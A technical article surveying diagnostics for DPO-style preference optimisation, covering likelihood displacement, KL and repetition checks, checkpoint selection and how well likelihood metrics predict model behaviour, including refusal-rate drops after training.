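A response of ten different words followed by the same word 50 times has a $\text{rep}_4$ of 0.81. One response per prompt is enough, but a few hundred prompts are necessary because loops may be rare. The share of responses above a threshold is more useful than the mean, because a few loops hardly change the mean. Long answers, tables and code contain legitimate repetition, so someone needs to read the flagged responses. Greedy decoding tends to produce more loops than sampling, so the test should include the settings that users will get.

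Measurements of response length should include the median, the upper quantiles and the share of responses that reach the generation limit. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that the Tülu 2 models generally gave longer answers after DPO. An increase could come from more detail, more padding or a failure to stop. Length also affects KL, entropy and repetition, so a change in length is a reason to recheck those figures.

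The last measure in this group uses text that people wrote. The per-token loss on $T$ tokens of ordinary held-out text is

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

It doesn't require generating text, and the same documents can be used for both models. It can reveal a broad decline in the model's language ability that KL misses because the model seldom generates text like those documents.

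The average can hide a decline in one language or domain, so each should have its own average. The Tülu 2 report, for example, found that DPO significantly lowered scores on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Overconfidence can also raise the loss even if the model has forgotten nothing. To check this, a developer can fit one temperature for each model on separate held-out text. If the gap in loss between the models then disappears, the trained model has mostly become overconfident.

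### Sampling from both models and scoring every response twice

A paired design shows which outputs are responsible for these changes:

1. Choose several hundred prompts outside the training data, including some on topics where a new behaviour would do harm.
2. Sample the same number of responses per prompt from the reference and from the trained model, at temperature 1 and without truncation.
3. Compute the log-probability of every response under both models, and subtract to get its log-ratio.
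4. Read the trained model's responses with the highest log-ratios and the reference model's responses with the lowest.
5. Count how often each behaviour found in this way occurs in the two sets of samples.

Wang and colleagues also started from the final model's own answers, but they used greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per prompt and can therefore miss an output that the model produces 10% of the time.

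Samples from both the trained model and the reference are necessary. A response that has lost ten or more log units is at least 22,000 times more likely under the reference than under the trained model. The total probability of such responses under the reference cannot exceed one, so on average they make up at most one in 22,000 samples from the trained model. For the same reason, responses that have gained ten or more log units almost never appear among samples from the reference, so a set of probes written by the reference model tends to miss the largest gains.

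The design needs no extra samples for KL, because the average log-ratio in each set gives one of the two divergences. It can also reveal changes that don't show up in the averages. Suppose training raises the share of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 50 and leaves the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged. The divergence from policy to reference is then about 0.09, less than half that of policy A, which had only learned to prefer the better answer. But 1,000 samples from the trained model would contain about 20 harmful answers, while 1,000 from the reference would probably contain none.

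In this example, every harmful answer has a log-ratio of about 5.3 and the others are slightly below zero, so sorting puts the harmful ones at the top. Real log-ratios are noisier. In the film-review model, samples for the same prompt typically differed by 3.6 log units, enough to push some harmful answers well down the list. The counts in step 5 are therefore a better measure of how common a behaviour is, and a random selection of samples should supplement those with the most extreme log-ratios.

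Summed log-ratios also favour long responses, so sorting again by the average per token and by the largest change at a single token brings up different cases. A response may rank high only because the model has become more likely to open with a certain phrase, which is easy to see in a token-by-token breakdown. A high log-ratio shows only that a response has become more likely, so people should judge the responses without knowing which model produced them.

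## Do likelihood shifts predict how the model behaves?

Likelihood shifts predict how the model behaves only in some settings. When Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, the preferred refusals became less likely and the models complied far more often. Cai and colleagues trained a model to write code, and it solved more problems than before even though the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell by about ten log units in the best run. The results differ because behaviour depends on which other responses gain probability, and a shift measured on the training pairs does not show that.

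### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They trained on about 370 of the 450 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a separate reward model picked the better one. They then trained each model with DPO for one epoch, or about 12 updates.

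On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Sampling error on 370 prompts is only a few percentage points, far too small to explain these drops. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain them either, because the training aimed only at refusal. Picking at random between responses with the same label gave similar results, which suggests that the drops didn't come from a reward model favouring the softer of two refusals and so indirectly teaching compliance.

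The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. This resembles the one-token runs in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues also trained on the two-refusal pairs alone and, separately, on pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases the chosen responses lost probability and the refusal rate fell, as it had on the full dataset. The fall is not very surprising for the non-refusal pairs, since their chosen responses comply with the request. The result for the two-refusal pairs is more informative because every chosen response showed the intended behaviour.

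The rejected responses came from the model itself, so most of their tokens probably had a high likelihood. On-policy sampling therefore does not prevent displacement. It may produce more of the harmful pairs once a model behaves well, because both samples will tend to show the good behaviour.

The learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate in the Gate-DPO runs, so a lower rate might do less damage. Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate at which the training loss still ended below its starting value, so the loss improved in the same run in which Llama lost more than half of its refusals.

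### What prevented the drop

Three changes to the data or the loss kept the refusal rate up:

| Training | Difference from the original run | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | none | large drop |
| DPO with an imitation term | the loss also rewards imitating the chosen response | no drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | every pair sets a refusal against a non-refusal | no drop, and chosen responses became more likely |
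| DPO on filtered pairs | only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores | a larger rise than with the imitation term |

Filtering beat the imitation term even though Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's strength for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. But 5% of the training set is only about 18 pairs, so one epoch over them is a single update at the stated batch size of 32. So little training could explain why the filtered run did no harm, but not why refusals became more common. The comparison did not include a random subset of 18 pairs, which would have shown how much the choice of pairs mattered. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but when more were kept, displacement returned and refusal rates fell.

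In most of the pairs with high CHES scores, both responses refused or both complied. A developer who already has the judge's labels could therefore drop such pairs without computing any embeddings. The human-labelled data come close to a test of this simpler filter, since every pair has one refusal and one compliant response. However, those responses also came from many different models. Cai and colleagues cite *More is less* (2025) for the finding that pairs drawn from several models can teach superficial shortcuts in safety training, so good results on such pairs may not carry over to pairs that the model wrote itself.

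### From one response to a whole behaviour

A refusal can take countless forms, and the refusal rate depends on their total probability. Let $B$ be the set of all responses to a prompt that show some behaviour. Training multiplies the probability of that behaviour by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,e^{h_\theta(y)}\;\big|\;y\in B\,\big]$$

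The right-hand side averages $e^{h_\theta(y)}$ over responses that the reference model would write and that show the behaviour. The likelihood diagnostics average $h_\theta(y)$ instead, and the two averages can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose half of a model's refusals, by probability, lose ten log units and the other half double in probability. The average log-ratio is then −4.65, but the model refuses as often as before. The average log-ratio is never higher than the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of refusal changes, so averaging over the reference model's own refusals tends to exaggerate the loss.

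The measured changes in behaviour are small when expressed in log units. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, a drop of 0.8 log units, and Gemma's fell by 0.4. In the best code-writing run, the share of correct solutions rose by 0.04 log units even though the log-likelihood of the chosen solutions fell by ten. A drop of less than one log unit in the probability of a whole behaviour can therefore badly damage a model, even though a chosen response can lose ten without harm.

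Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. They also suggest that benign cases may not need a remedy.

The rejected responses give some indication of whether displacement will be benign or catastrophic. In the programming data, every rejected solution failed at least one test, so lowering its likelihood did not directly oppose the goal of writing correct code. In the refusal data, most rejected responses were refusals, so lowering their likelihood worked against the behaviour the training was meant to strengthen. This distinction fits both experiments, but they were not designed as a comparison to test it, and they also differ in model, task and learning rate.

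### The argument that displacement is part of learning

Some researchers see falling chosen likelihoods as more than a harmless side effect. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that a model has to lower them to learn complex preferences. Their argument starts from a distribution that weights each response by how many times more likely training has made it:

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

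They call this the Differential Information Distribution and interpret it as a description of what the model has learned. For example, if training has made safe sentences more likely, $q$ puts most of its weight on them.

Won and colleagues expect the entropy of $q$ to depend on which of two ways the model changes. If the model reinforces what it already favoured, they expect $q$ to have lower entropy than the reference model. If it smooths its distribution by spreading probability more broadly, they expect $q$ to have higher entropy. They expect general instruction-following to require smoothing because it involves many criteria at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety.

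Displacement then follows because SFT has often placed the chosen responses near the peaks of the reference distribution, and smoothing lowers those peaks. For preferences about factual correctness, Won and colleagues expect the model to reinforce its best answers instead. They prove separately that DPO's log-ratio reward is the right one under certain assumptions about the data, but they describe the link between entropy and smoothing as qualitative.

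To test the first part of the argument, they trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They estimated the entropy of the preferences by training a second model without a reference term and measuring how varied its responses were. The estimates ranged from 464 to 696 nats (natural-log units of entropy) on UltraFeedback, where the reference model had about 374, and from 694 to 882 on Magpie-Pro, where the reference model had a little over 410. Under standard DPO, the chosen responses lost probability on both datasets, as predicted.

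These are entropies of whole responses, which grow with length. A model that writes longer answers would also have higher entropy, so the comparison should include average response lengths.

### Keeping the chosen likelihood up on purpose

If displacement is part of learning, preventing it should hurt performance. Shi, Land and colleagues had already given a reason to suspect this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where they reported that a higher likelihood of good answers did not ensure better performance. Won and colleagues later tested the idea more directly with DPO-PG, a DPO variant that adjusts each gradient step so that the chosen responses gain probability while the rejected ones lose it or stay level. They regard their results as consistent with the earlier work.

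They compared it with standard DPO at four values of $\beta$ on Magpie-Pro and on a second dataset, Magpie-G27. Arena-Hard and WildBench both test open-ended instruction-following, the first with a win rate and the second with a rating:

| Dataset and method | Entropy of $q$ (nats) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, DPO | 236–426 | 18.5–23.4% | 1,142–1,147 |
| Magpie-Pro, DPO-PG | 264 | 19.6% | 1,130 |
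| Magpie-G27, DPO | 421–651 | 25.4–30.0% | 1,137–1,149 |
| Magpie-G27, DPO-PG | 324 | 24.0% | 1,130 |

Raising the likelihood of chosen responses was associated with better factual answers and somewhat worse open-ended ones. DPO-PG, which raises this likelihood, had the lowest WildBench rating on both datasets and the lowest Arena-Hard win rate on one. It ranked higher than standard DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks that draw on knowledge and reasoning. Won and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma-2-9B.

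The experiment supports the claim that a higher chosen likelihood is not always better. It supports the explanation in terms of entropy much less well. Within the standard DPO runs, the one with the highest entropy had the lowest Arena-Hard win rate on both datasets, which is the reverse of what a benefit from high entropy would produce. On Magpie-Pro, three of the four DPO runs also had an entropy below that of the reference model from the first experiment. If both experiments used the same reference, the theory would class those three as reinforcement. (Won and colleagues flag the lowest value, 236, as a possible outlier.)

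The two sets of estimates also disagree. According to the theory, once DPO has converged, $q$ should match the preference distribution estimated in the first experiment. On Magpie-Pro, the first method gives 694 to 882 nats and the second gives 236 to 426. The runs may not have converged, or the estimates may be unreliable.

A simpler possible explanation for the pattern in the benchmarks is that DPO-PG changes the model less than standard DPO does. The model would then forget less of what it knew and also learn less about writing good open-ended answers. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence from the reference would help to rule this out.

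### Does the account cover unrelated text?

Smoothing explains why likely responses lose probability, but it implies that unlikely ones gain. In their synthetic experiments, Won and colleagues produce smoothing by dividing all of a model's scores by a number greater than one. Applying this with a divisor of 2 to the four outputs from the squeezing example gives:

| Output | Before | After smoothing |
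|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.583 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.144 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.021 |

The least likely output becomes about 20 times more likely. In the mass-dynamics experiments, unrelated text instead lost probability, and the top tokens along the chosen response gained it. Smoothing of this kind cannot have produced either result. The theory also excludes unrelated text, because it assumes that responses with almost no probability under the reference have almost no weight in $q$.

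Both processes could occur in one model, with training spreading probability across many good answers while suppressing scrambled sentences. But the suppression would then need its own explanation, such as the squeezing effect. The diversity measurements also fit poorly with the smoothing account, since Karouzos and colleagues found that answers usually became more alike after DPO.

Displacement can also occur without smoothing. In the example with two policies that share the same margin, the reference distribution has an entropy of 1.31. The entropy of $q$ is 0.10 for policy B, which writes unrelated text 95% of the time, and 0.39 for the version of B that writes another good answer 95% of the time. In both versions $q$ is highly concentrated, yet the chosen response has lost 2.81 log units. The chosen response can therefore also lose probability to a single other output, and low entropy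 does not show whether that output is good. This does not contradict Won and colleagues, whose claim covers only reinforcement and smoothing.

### Choosing a checkpoint by the chosen reward

A newer model lost abilities as the likelihood of its chosen responses fell. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on customer-service tasks, in which the model talks to a simulated customer and calls tools, for example to change a booking. The test, tau2-bench, has 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecom and banking.

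Tang built 161 preference pairs from the model's own attempts. Each pair comes from the point at which a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, with the successful action as the chosen response. He then ran DPO in 16 configurations that varied $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of updates, and tested each resulting model on the benchmark. The paper gives figures for three of them. The rejected reward follows by subtracting the margin from the chosen reward:

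| Updates | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Preference accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | 93% | best of the 16 |
| 150 | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | 91% | banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150, at a higher learning rate | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | 94% | severe forgetting in airline and retail |

Picking the checkpoint with the largest margin or the highest preference accuracy would have meant picking the worst of the three. Tang reports that configurations with a positive chosen reward improved the model, while those with a negative one caused severe forgetting. He considers the sign of the chosen reward the most useful of the three signals. It is also useful in practice because it is the same whether or not the log includes the factor $\beta$.

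However, the published figures can't show that the chosen reward predicts the outcome better than the rejected reward or the margin does. In these three runs, the rejected reward ranks the models in the same order, and so does the margin if smaller counts as better. All three measures may reflect how strongly each run optimised the model. The first two runs used the same $\beta$ and learning rate, so 50 more updates were enough to turn a useful model into a damaged one. A table of all 16 runs would show whether the chosen reward still predicts the outcome among runs with similar margins.

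A positive sign also cannot show that a checkpoint has learned anything. An untrained copy would score zero, and the best run scored only 0.03. Averaging over a slightly different set of examples could make such a small value negative. The sign can still help to reject a damaged checkpoint.

The benefit of the best checkpoint is uncertain. It averaged 0.355 over all tasks, compared with 0.338 for the same system before DPO. Across the airline and retail tasks, 40 improved and 25 got worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. Tang also selected this checkpoint from 16 using the same tasks on which he reported its score, and the preference pairs came from the same benchmark. Testing the rule properly would mean picking a checkpoint by its chosen reward and then evaluating it on new tasks.

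Tang trained an earlier version of the system without the planning prompt that the deployed model receives, and the average score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. This failure could easily go unnoticed in a likelihood log, because likelihoods measured under the training prompts would come from a setting that no user encounters. It therefore makes sense to compute the chosen reward with the deployment prompt.

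### Ranking datasets by training statistics

Picking a checkpoint is easier than picking a dataset, because a badly damaged model stands out. Cai and colleagues looked for statistics that could rank their programming datasets, which differed only in the source of the rejected solutions. Three of the runs with a 14-billion-parameter model have full likelihood figures, measured on 512 fixed prompts:

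| Source of rejected solutions | Chosen change | Rejected change | Margin | Solved, sampling | Solved, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, after SFT | −6.8 | −16.3 | 9.6 | 58.2% | 63.3% |
| The same model before SFT | −8.2 | −44.4 | 36.1 | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| 3B model | −10.2 | −63.5 | 53.3 | 62.6% | 64.3% |

The margin ranks the three datasets correctly when the model samples its solutions, but not when it uses greedy decoding. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell most in the best run, so choosing the dataset with the smallest drop would have meant picking the worst one for sampled solutions. All 512 rejected solutions became less likely in every run, so the share of rejected solutions that became less likely cannot rank the runs. Preference accuracy has the same weakness once most pairs have a positive margin.

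Over a larger set of sources, the average change in the likelihood of the chosen responses had almost no correlation with the model's improvement (0.02). The fall in the likelihood of the rejected responses correlated with it only weakly (0.35).

One likelihood measure was somewhat better at predicting regressions, the problems that the model solved before DPO but not afterwards. Cai and colleagues found between 215 and 324 regressions per run, out of 5,000 problems. Runs in which a larger share of the chosen responses kept their likelihood had fewer regressions, with a correlation of −0.72. That share had a correlation of only 0.51 with overall improvement and −0.11 with the number of newly solved problems.

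This would make sense if a stable chosen likelihood indicates that the model has kept its existing abilities but is a poor guide to whether it has acquired new ones. The evidence is thin, though. The correlations cover seven sources, one more than the paper lists individually, and with seven points a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Cai and colleagues also computed 18 such correlations, so a few fairly strong ones could arise by chance.

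The best predictor needed no training run at all. The tendency of less likely rejected solutions to produce better models held for all four model sizes:

| Size of the trained model | Sources compared | Correlation with problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5 | −0.97 |
| 14B | 6 | −0.87 |
| 32B | 7 | −0.75 |
| 72B | 8 | −0.84 |

Most of this relationship comes from the contrast between two groups. A model's own wrong solutions were likely under the reference and made poor training data, while wrong solutions from smaller models were less likely and worked better. Among the smaller models the relationship is weak, and for the 32B model the correlation across the five smaller sources is slightly positive, at about 0.24. The controlled experiment, which compared more and less likely solutions from the same source over 15 training runs, is therefore stronger evidence that likelihood itself matters.

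### The record so far

The measurements have been better at detecting the loss of an existing behaviour than at predicting improvement:

| Measurement | Behaviour | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in chosen likelihood | refusing unsafe requests | 2 models, 4 training sets | refusals dropped on the 3 sets with displacement and not on the fourth |
| Sign of the chosen reward | completing tool-calling tasks | 16 runs, 3 with published figures | negative runs showed severe forgetting |
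| Margin | completing tool-calling tasks | 3 published runs | highest in the worst run |
| Preference accuracy | completing tool-calling tasks | 3 published runs | highest in the worst run |
| Average change in chosen likelihood | solving programming problems | 7 rejected-response sources | no relationship |
| Share of chosen responses that kept their likelihood | still solving earlier problems | 7 rejected-response sources | moderate relationship |
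| Likelihood of rejected responses before training | solving programming problems | 26 runs on 4 model sizes, plus 15 controlled runs | lower likelihood usually better |

The DPO-PG results fit the same pattern, since keeping the chosen likelihood up helped with factual questions but not with open-ended requests. The model could already produce refusals, correct tool calls and known facts before preference optimisation, which may be why the likelihood of good examples helps predict them.

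Of these experiments, only the refusal experiment both found a large change in behaviour and directly tested its cause, but its two models date from 2024. The experiments on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 measured programming and tool use, so they do not show whether a newer chat model would lose its refusals in the same way.

Falls in the likelihood of unrelated text have the weakest record of predicting how the model behaves. The Gate-DPO pilot was too small to test the link, and none of these experiments lets us estimate how much quality a model loses for a given fall in log-likelihood.

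## Which diagnostics should accompany a margin-based run?

No single likelihood metric reliably predicts how a model will behave, so a margin-based run needs several measurements with different weaknesses. Some only require scoring existing text, which takes so little compute that they can be repeated throughout training. Others require the model to generate answers, so it makes sense to save them for checkpoints and release candidates.

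### A working set in order of cost

The compute figures in this table assume responses of about 250 tokens. One forward pass means scoring one response with one model. "Published" marks measurements that researchers have used on DPO runs. "Inferred" marks recommendations that follow from the evidence but that no one has tested directly.

| When | Measurement | Rough cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
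| Every logging step | Chosen and rejected log-probabilities, separately | nothing beyond training | published |
| Every logging step | The same per token, and the lowest token probability in each rejected response | nothing beyond training | inferred |
| Every checkpoint | Eight fixed probes for each of 500 held-out prompts | 4,000 forward passes | published |
| Every checkpoint | Loss on a million tokens of ordinary text | equal to 4,000 forward passes | inferred |
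| Every checkpoint | KL, length and repetition, from one answer to each of 500 prompts | 125,000 generated tokens and 1,000 forward passes | inferred, with a published KL estimator |
| Before release | The behaviour that the pairs target, from four answers to each of 500 prompts | 500,000 generated tokens | published |
| Before release | Behaviours that the pairs do not target | 500,000 generated tokens for each | inferred |

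DPO runs both responses in a pair through two models, then runs a backward pass for each response through the trained model. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each pair takes the equivalent of about eight forward passes. A run on 64,000 pairs therefore takes the equivalent of about 512,000 forward passes, and scoring 4,000 probes at a checkpoint adds less than 1%. Generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as scoring one, but generation is slower because the model has to produce tokens one after another.

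In small runs, the measurements can take more compute than the training. Tang's best checkpoint took 100 updates with eight pairs per device, or about 6,400 forward passes on a single device. Scoring 4,000 probes would add more than half that number. The behaviour test is larger, with 375 tasks of up to 50 steps each. For a run of this size, a developer could use fewer probes and score them only at the end.

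Tests of untargeted behaviour should start with what the model already does well. The banking score collapsed in Tang's overtrained run, and the Tülu 2 models lost multilingual ability after DPO. For any chat model, the tests should also cover refusals of unsafe requests, even if the preference pairs are only about style.

All scoring should use the prompt and numerical precision of the deployed model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of length-normalised DPO with an added SFT term, reports margins on 98 held-out pairs, some about style and some about tool calls. With 16-bit numbers, the tool-call margin was larger than the style margin at all four checkpoints in all eight training runs. With a 4-bit format, the style margin was larger at the last two checkpoints, again in all eight runs. A developer who tested only one format could therefore be wrong about which margin is larger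 in the other.

### Why margins should not rank methods

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, studied the trade-off between the margin and the likelihood of the chosen responses. Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$, usually a little below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-f\,h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

At $f=1$ this is standard DPO. A lower factor weakens the push on the rejected response. After one small step, the chosen log-probability is higher than under DPO by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$. The margin is lower by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(\lVert g_l\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle)$. For a chosen gradient of length 1, a rejected gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the changes are:

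| $f$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.52 | −2.20 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.60 |

Yang and colleagues checked the signs of both terms on UltraFeedback test pairs, using an SFT version of Llama 3-8B. A lower factor would help the chosen response on 71.4% of the pairs and reduce the margin on 81.7%. An appendix gives the opposite sign for the second figure, but the reported average agrees with the main text. The derivation assumes that both losses give a pair the same weight, which is exactly true only at the start of training.

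A factor of 0.95 changes a single step very little, but it makes the loss sensitive to a joint fall in the two responses' log-ratios. If both log-ratios change by $c$, the expression in the square brackets changes by $(1-f)c$. With $f=0.95$, a joint fall of 100 log units lowers the expression by 5, which raises the loss. With $f=1.05$, the same fall would reduce the loss. When Yang and colleagues tried 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

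They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch with many fixed factors and several schedules. Smaller factors gave higher chosen likelihoods and lower preference accuracy. At 0.99, the chosen likelihoods were clearly higher than under DPO, while preference accuracy was nearly unchanged. These are some of the scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o graded:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
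|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f=0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Ranking these runs by preference accuracy would favour DPO and factors close to 1, although neither model got its best score from DPO. Ranking them by chosen likelihood would favour a factor of 0.5, which scored worst of the preference-trained settings for both models. The table also doesn't establish which factor is best. With Llama, a factor of 0.9 scored 0.23 higher than DPO, but it also scored 0.29 higher than the neighbouring factor of 0.95, so differences of this size may be chance.

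A model can assign much higher likelihood to the chosen responses without producing better output. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 4.5 on the test set's chosen responses with $f=0.95$ and 19.0 with DPO. That is a difference of about 1.4 log units per token, or nearly 290 over a 200-token response. Yet on MT-Bench, $f=0.95$ scored slightly below DPO with Llama and the same as DPO with Qwen.

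Yang and colleagues also found that training with factors near 1 consistently beat DPO when another language model judged the answers. But they gave the judge a reference answer from the dataset and told it to consider which answer was closer to the reference, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely.

The trade-off was almost absent when Mouiche and Bahi tested DPO-Shift on Pythia-410M, so its strength probably depends on the model and the schedule.

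Some losses also set their own target for the gap between responses. In *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026), the preference term becomes exactly zero once the chosen response is 1.5 log units more likely than the rejected one. Ranking such a method against DPO by margin would partly compare their targets. Judging from these results, it would be fairer to compute the ordinary margin outside the loss and compare behaviour at equal margins or equal KL.

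### Patterns and next checks

The table combines the three likelihood patterns that Chen, Wu and colleagues describe with measurements from outside the preference pair. Its readings and next checks are mostly inferences from the experiments. Several patterns can occur in the same run.

| Pattern | Likely readings | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | intended change, or memorised responses | chosen likelihood on held-out pairs and rephrasings |
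| Both up | the push on the chosen response carries over to the rejected one | how often samples show the rejected behaviour |
| Both down, probes stable | a move to other good answers, or to bad answers that the probes miss | samples with the highest log-ratios, and counts of the target behaviour |
| Everything down, top output up | squeezing, or sharpening that SFT would also cause | repetition and diversity, and a comparison run with more SFT |
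| Margin flat, behaviour improving | gains outside the pairs, an added SFT term at work, or chance | a repeat on new prompts, and a comparison run with SFT alone |
| Likelihoods healthy, behaviour worse | wrong labels, or a prompt that differs from deployment | a sample of the pairs, and rescoring with the deployed prompt |

The following invented training log describes a run on pairs about helpfulness, with $\beta=0.1$, chosen responses of 250 tokens and rejected responses of 200. Changes are measured from the reference model in log units, with the change per token in brackets.

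| Measurement (invented data) | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged margin | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Preference accuracy | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| Chosen responses | +3 (+0.01) | −2 (−0.01) | −20 (−0.08) |
| Rejected responses | −8 (−0.04) | −22 (−0.11) | −60 (−0.30) |
| Unrelated sentences of 20 tokens | −0.4 (−0.02) | −1 (−0.05) | −14 (−0.70) |
| Top tokens along the chosen response | +2 | +5 | +30 |
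| Loss on ordinary text (2.10 at the start) | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.19 |
| KL from policy to reference | 4 | 9 | 31 |
| Answers that end in a loop | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Wins against the SFT model | 57% | 61% | 58% |
| Refusals of unsafe requests (90% at the start) | 90% | 89% | 71% |

Step 2,000 looks better on the margin and preference accuracy, but worse on almost everything else. The top tokens have gained probability while the chosen, rejected and unrelated texts have all lost it, and more answers end in loops. Per token, the unrelated sentences have fallen more than twice as far as the rejected responses, although the summed scores make their fall look small by comparison. The refusal rate has dropped by 19 points, even though the pairs had nothing to do with refusals, and with 500 prompts a drop of that size can't be explained by chance.

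Choosing between steps 500 and 1,000 is harder. At step 1,000 the chosen reward is slightly negative, so Tang's rule of keeping it positive would favour step 500. But the fall is only 0.01 per token, and the probes and refusal rate have barely changed. The win rate is four points higher at step 1,000, but with 500 prompts the standard error of that difference is about three points. A developer could discard step 2,000 without further tests and compare the other two checkpoints on 2,000 new prompts, which would halve the standard error.

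### What a bad reading calls for

Researchers have mostly compared remedies with standard DPO rather than testing them as responses to particular diagnostic readings. The matches between readings and remedies suggested here are therefore inferences, even where a remedy itself has published support.

If the chosen responses lose probability and the target behaviour gets worse, the simplest change is to add an SFT term on the chosen responses. The term's weight matters because DPO itself pushes their probability up with a weight of at most $\beta$. Cho and colleagues point out that with $\beta=0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes at least ten times as hard.

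A bounded rejected term limits how much the loss can fall when training makes the rejected response less likely. In Cho and colleagues' method, at the default setting and with a single pair, the chosen response's probability can't fall below half its reference value as long as the loss never rises. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 74.3 on IFEval, compared with 72.7 for DPO and 73.5 for DPO with an SFT term. Each result comes from one run on 541 prompts, so the differences could be due to chance.

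Reward calibration is an option when the gradients show that the push on the rejected response dominates. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that it lengthened training from about 11 to 11.4 hours on Mistral-7B with small adapters, and from 50 to 59 minutes when they trained all of Pythia-410M. The calibration made little difference to most runs that were already healthy.

Gating suits runs in which the rejected responses already contain very unlikely tokens. Afanasyev and Iov instead address the same problem with a penalty that grows quickly once a rejected token's probability falls below about 0.29.

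If displacement is concentrated in pairs whose responses show the same behaviour, filtering out those pairs addresses the cause more directly than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues filtered pairs by hidden embeddings. Tang used a simpler rule in part of his pipeline, dropping pairs whose texts were more than 80% similar.

Fresh on-policy pairs can replace rejected responses that the model has almost stopped writing, but the new pairs need the same filter.

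Stopping earlier is enough if a saved checkpoint passes the behaviour tests. This requires only running those tests, so it makes sense to try it before changing the loss.

### Keeping the checks independent

A quantity becomes a weaker check on the result once it is added to the loss. With an SFT term, a rise in the likelihood of the training set's chosen responses mainly shows that the term works. Cho and colleagues found that this likelihood approached 100% while the model moved far from the reference. Similarly, a bounded loss partly builds in a stable chosen reward, and a run with reward calibration will tend to stay in the disentanglement band whether or not its answers improve. Held-out pairs, rephrasings by another writer and the model's own samples can still provide independent evidence.

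Choosing a checkpoint by a test weakens that test in a similar way, so the final evaluation needs separate prompts.

None of these measurements has an established universal threshold. Mouiche and Bahi used the same default thresholds for four models and two datasets, and the gate's activation rate varied from about 20% to 45%. They consider the threshold the setting that depends most on the model and data. Tang's rule about the sign of the chosen reward comes from one model and one benchmark.

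A developer can instead set limits for each project by training twice with different random seeds and running extra SFT for comparison. A change deserves attention if it is clearly larger than the difference between the two seeded runs and does not appear in the SFT run. This recommendation is also an inference.

### What developers report

Accounts of DPO runs from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways to choose a checkpoint. Most of these accounts come from research groups that fine-tuned open models, and there are too few to show what is common practice.

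Some groups chose checkpoints by the model's behaviour. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained with DPO plus an SFT term, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and picked the one with the highest accuracy on a development set. In its earlier SFT stage, choosing by evaluation loss would have meant using step 600 for every model, but two of them performed best at step 1,396. The researchers tested at most four SFT checkpoints per model because each test meant running the agent on four benchmarks.

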